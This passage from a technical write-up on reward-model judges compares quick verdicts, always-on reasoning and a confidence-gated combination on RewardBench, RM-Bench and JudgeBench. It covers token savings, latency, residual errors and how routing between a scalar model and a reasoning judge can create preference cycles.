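- **Focus:** how little probability goes to the 20 most likely tokens other than A and B.

The thresholds are the average values on training pairs that the quick verdict got right. Results for the 8B model were:

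| Benchmark | Quick verdict only | Always reasoning | Combined | Tokens saved | Seconds, always reasoning | Seconds, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% | 21.2 | 11.9 |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% | 25.1 | 16.3 |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% | 32.1 | 29.0 |

The combined system was about as accurate as always reasoning and used 22.5% fewer tokens on average. The reduction was smallest on JudgeBench, where most pairs are difficult, so a developer who mainly judges close pairs should expect a small saving.

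Reasoning increases a judge's response time much more than its computation. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B, thinking used at most 2.5 times the computation of a direct verdict. Wu and colleagues' judge, built on the same model, took 0.05 seconds for a quick verdict and 21.5 seconds with reasoning. A model can read a prompt's tokens all at once, but it has to write its reasoning one token at a time.

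Some errors remain because a wrong quick verdict can have high confidence, so the model skips reasoning. The 8B model skipped reasoning in 38.9% of 14,632 cases and was wrong in 214 of those, including 64 that reasoning would have corrected. Reasoning can also replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. In 25.7% of all JudgeBench cases, reasoning was right and the quick verdict was wrong, while in 18.1% the reverse was true. A system that always chose the better of the two verdicts would score 90.3%, compared with 73.0% for the combined system.

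Other systems send uncertain pairs to a separate judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) passes them from a scalar reward model to DeepSeek-R1. For the same number of calls to R1, this worked better than choosing pairs at random, both on benchmarks and in training a policy. The study suggests sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators as well. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) instead chooses which cases to reason about within a fixed budget. Its method allows for new cases that differ from the training data, but if it allows for too large a difference, it limits computation too strictly and uses reasoning too little.

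Systems that use a reasoning judge only when a quick verdict is uncertain save money, but they don't necessarily make verdicts more consistent. A quick verdict can depend on the order of the answers and still have high enough confidence that the system skips reasoning. Adding a reasoning judge to a scalar model can also introduce cycles, which scalar scores alone rule out. Suppose the scalar model scores A at 1.0, B at 0.5 and C at 0, and the system sends pairs with a gap below 0.8 to the reasoning judge. A beats C on the scalar scores because their gap is 1.0. If the reasoning judge prefers B to A and C to B, the combined verdicts form a cycle.
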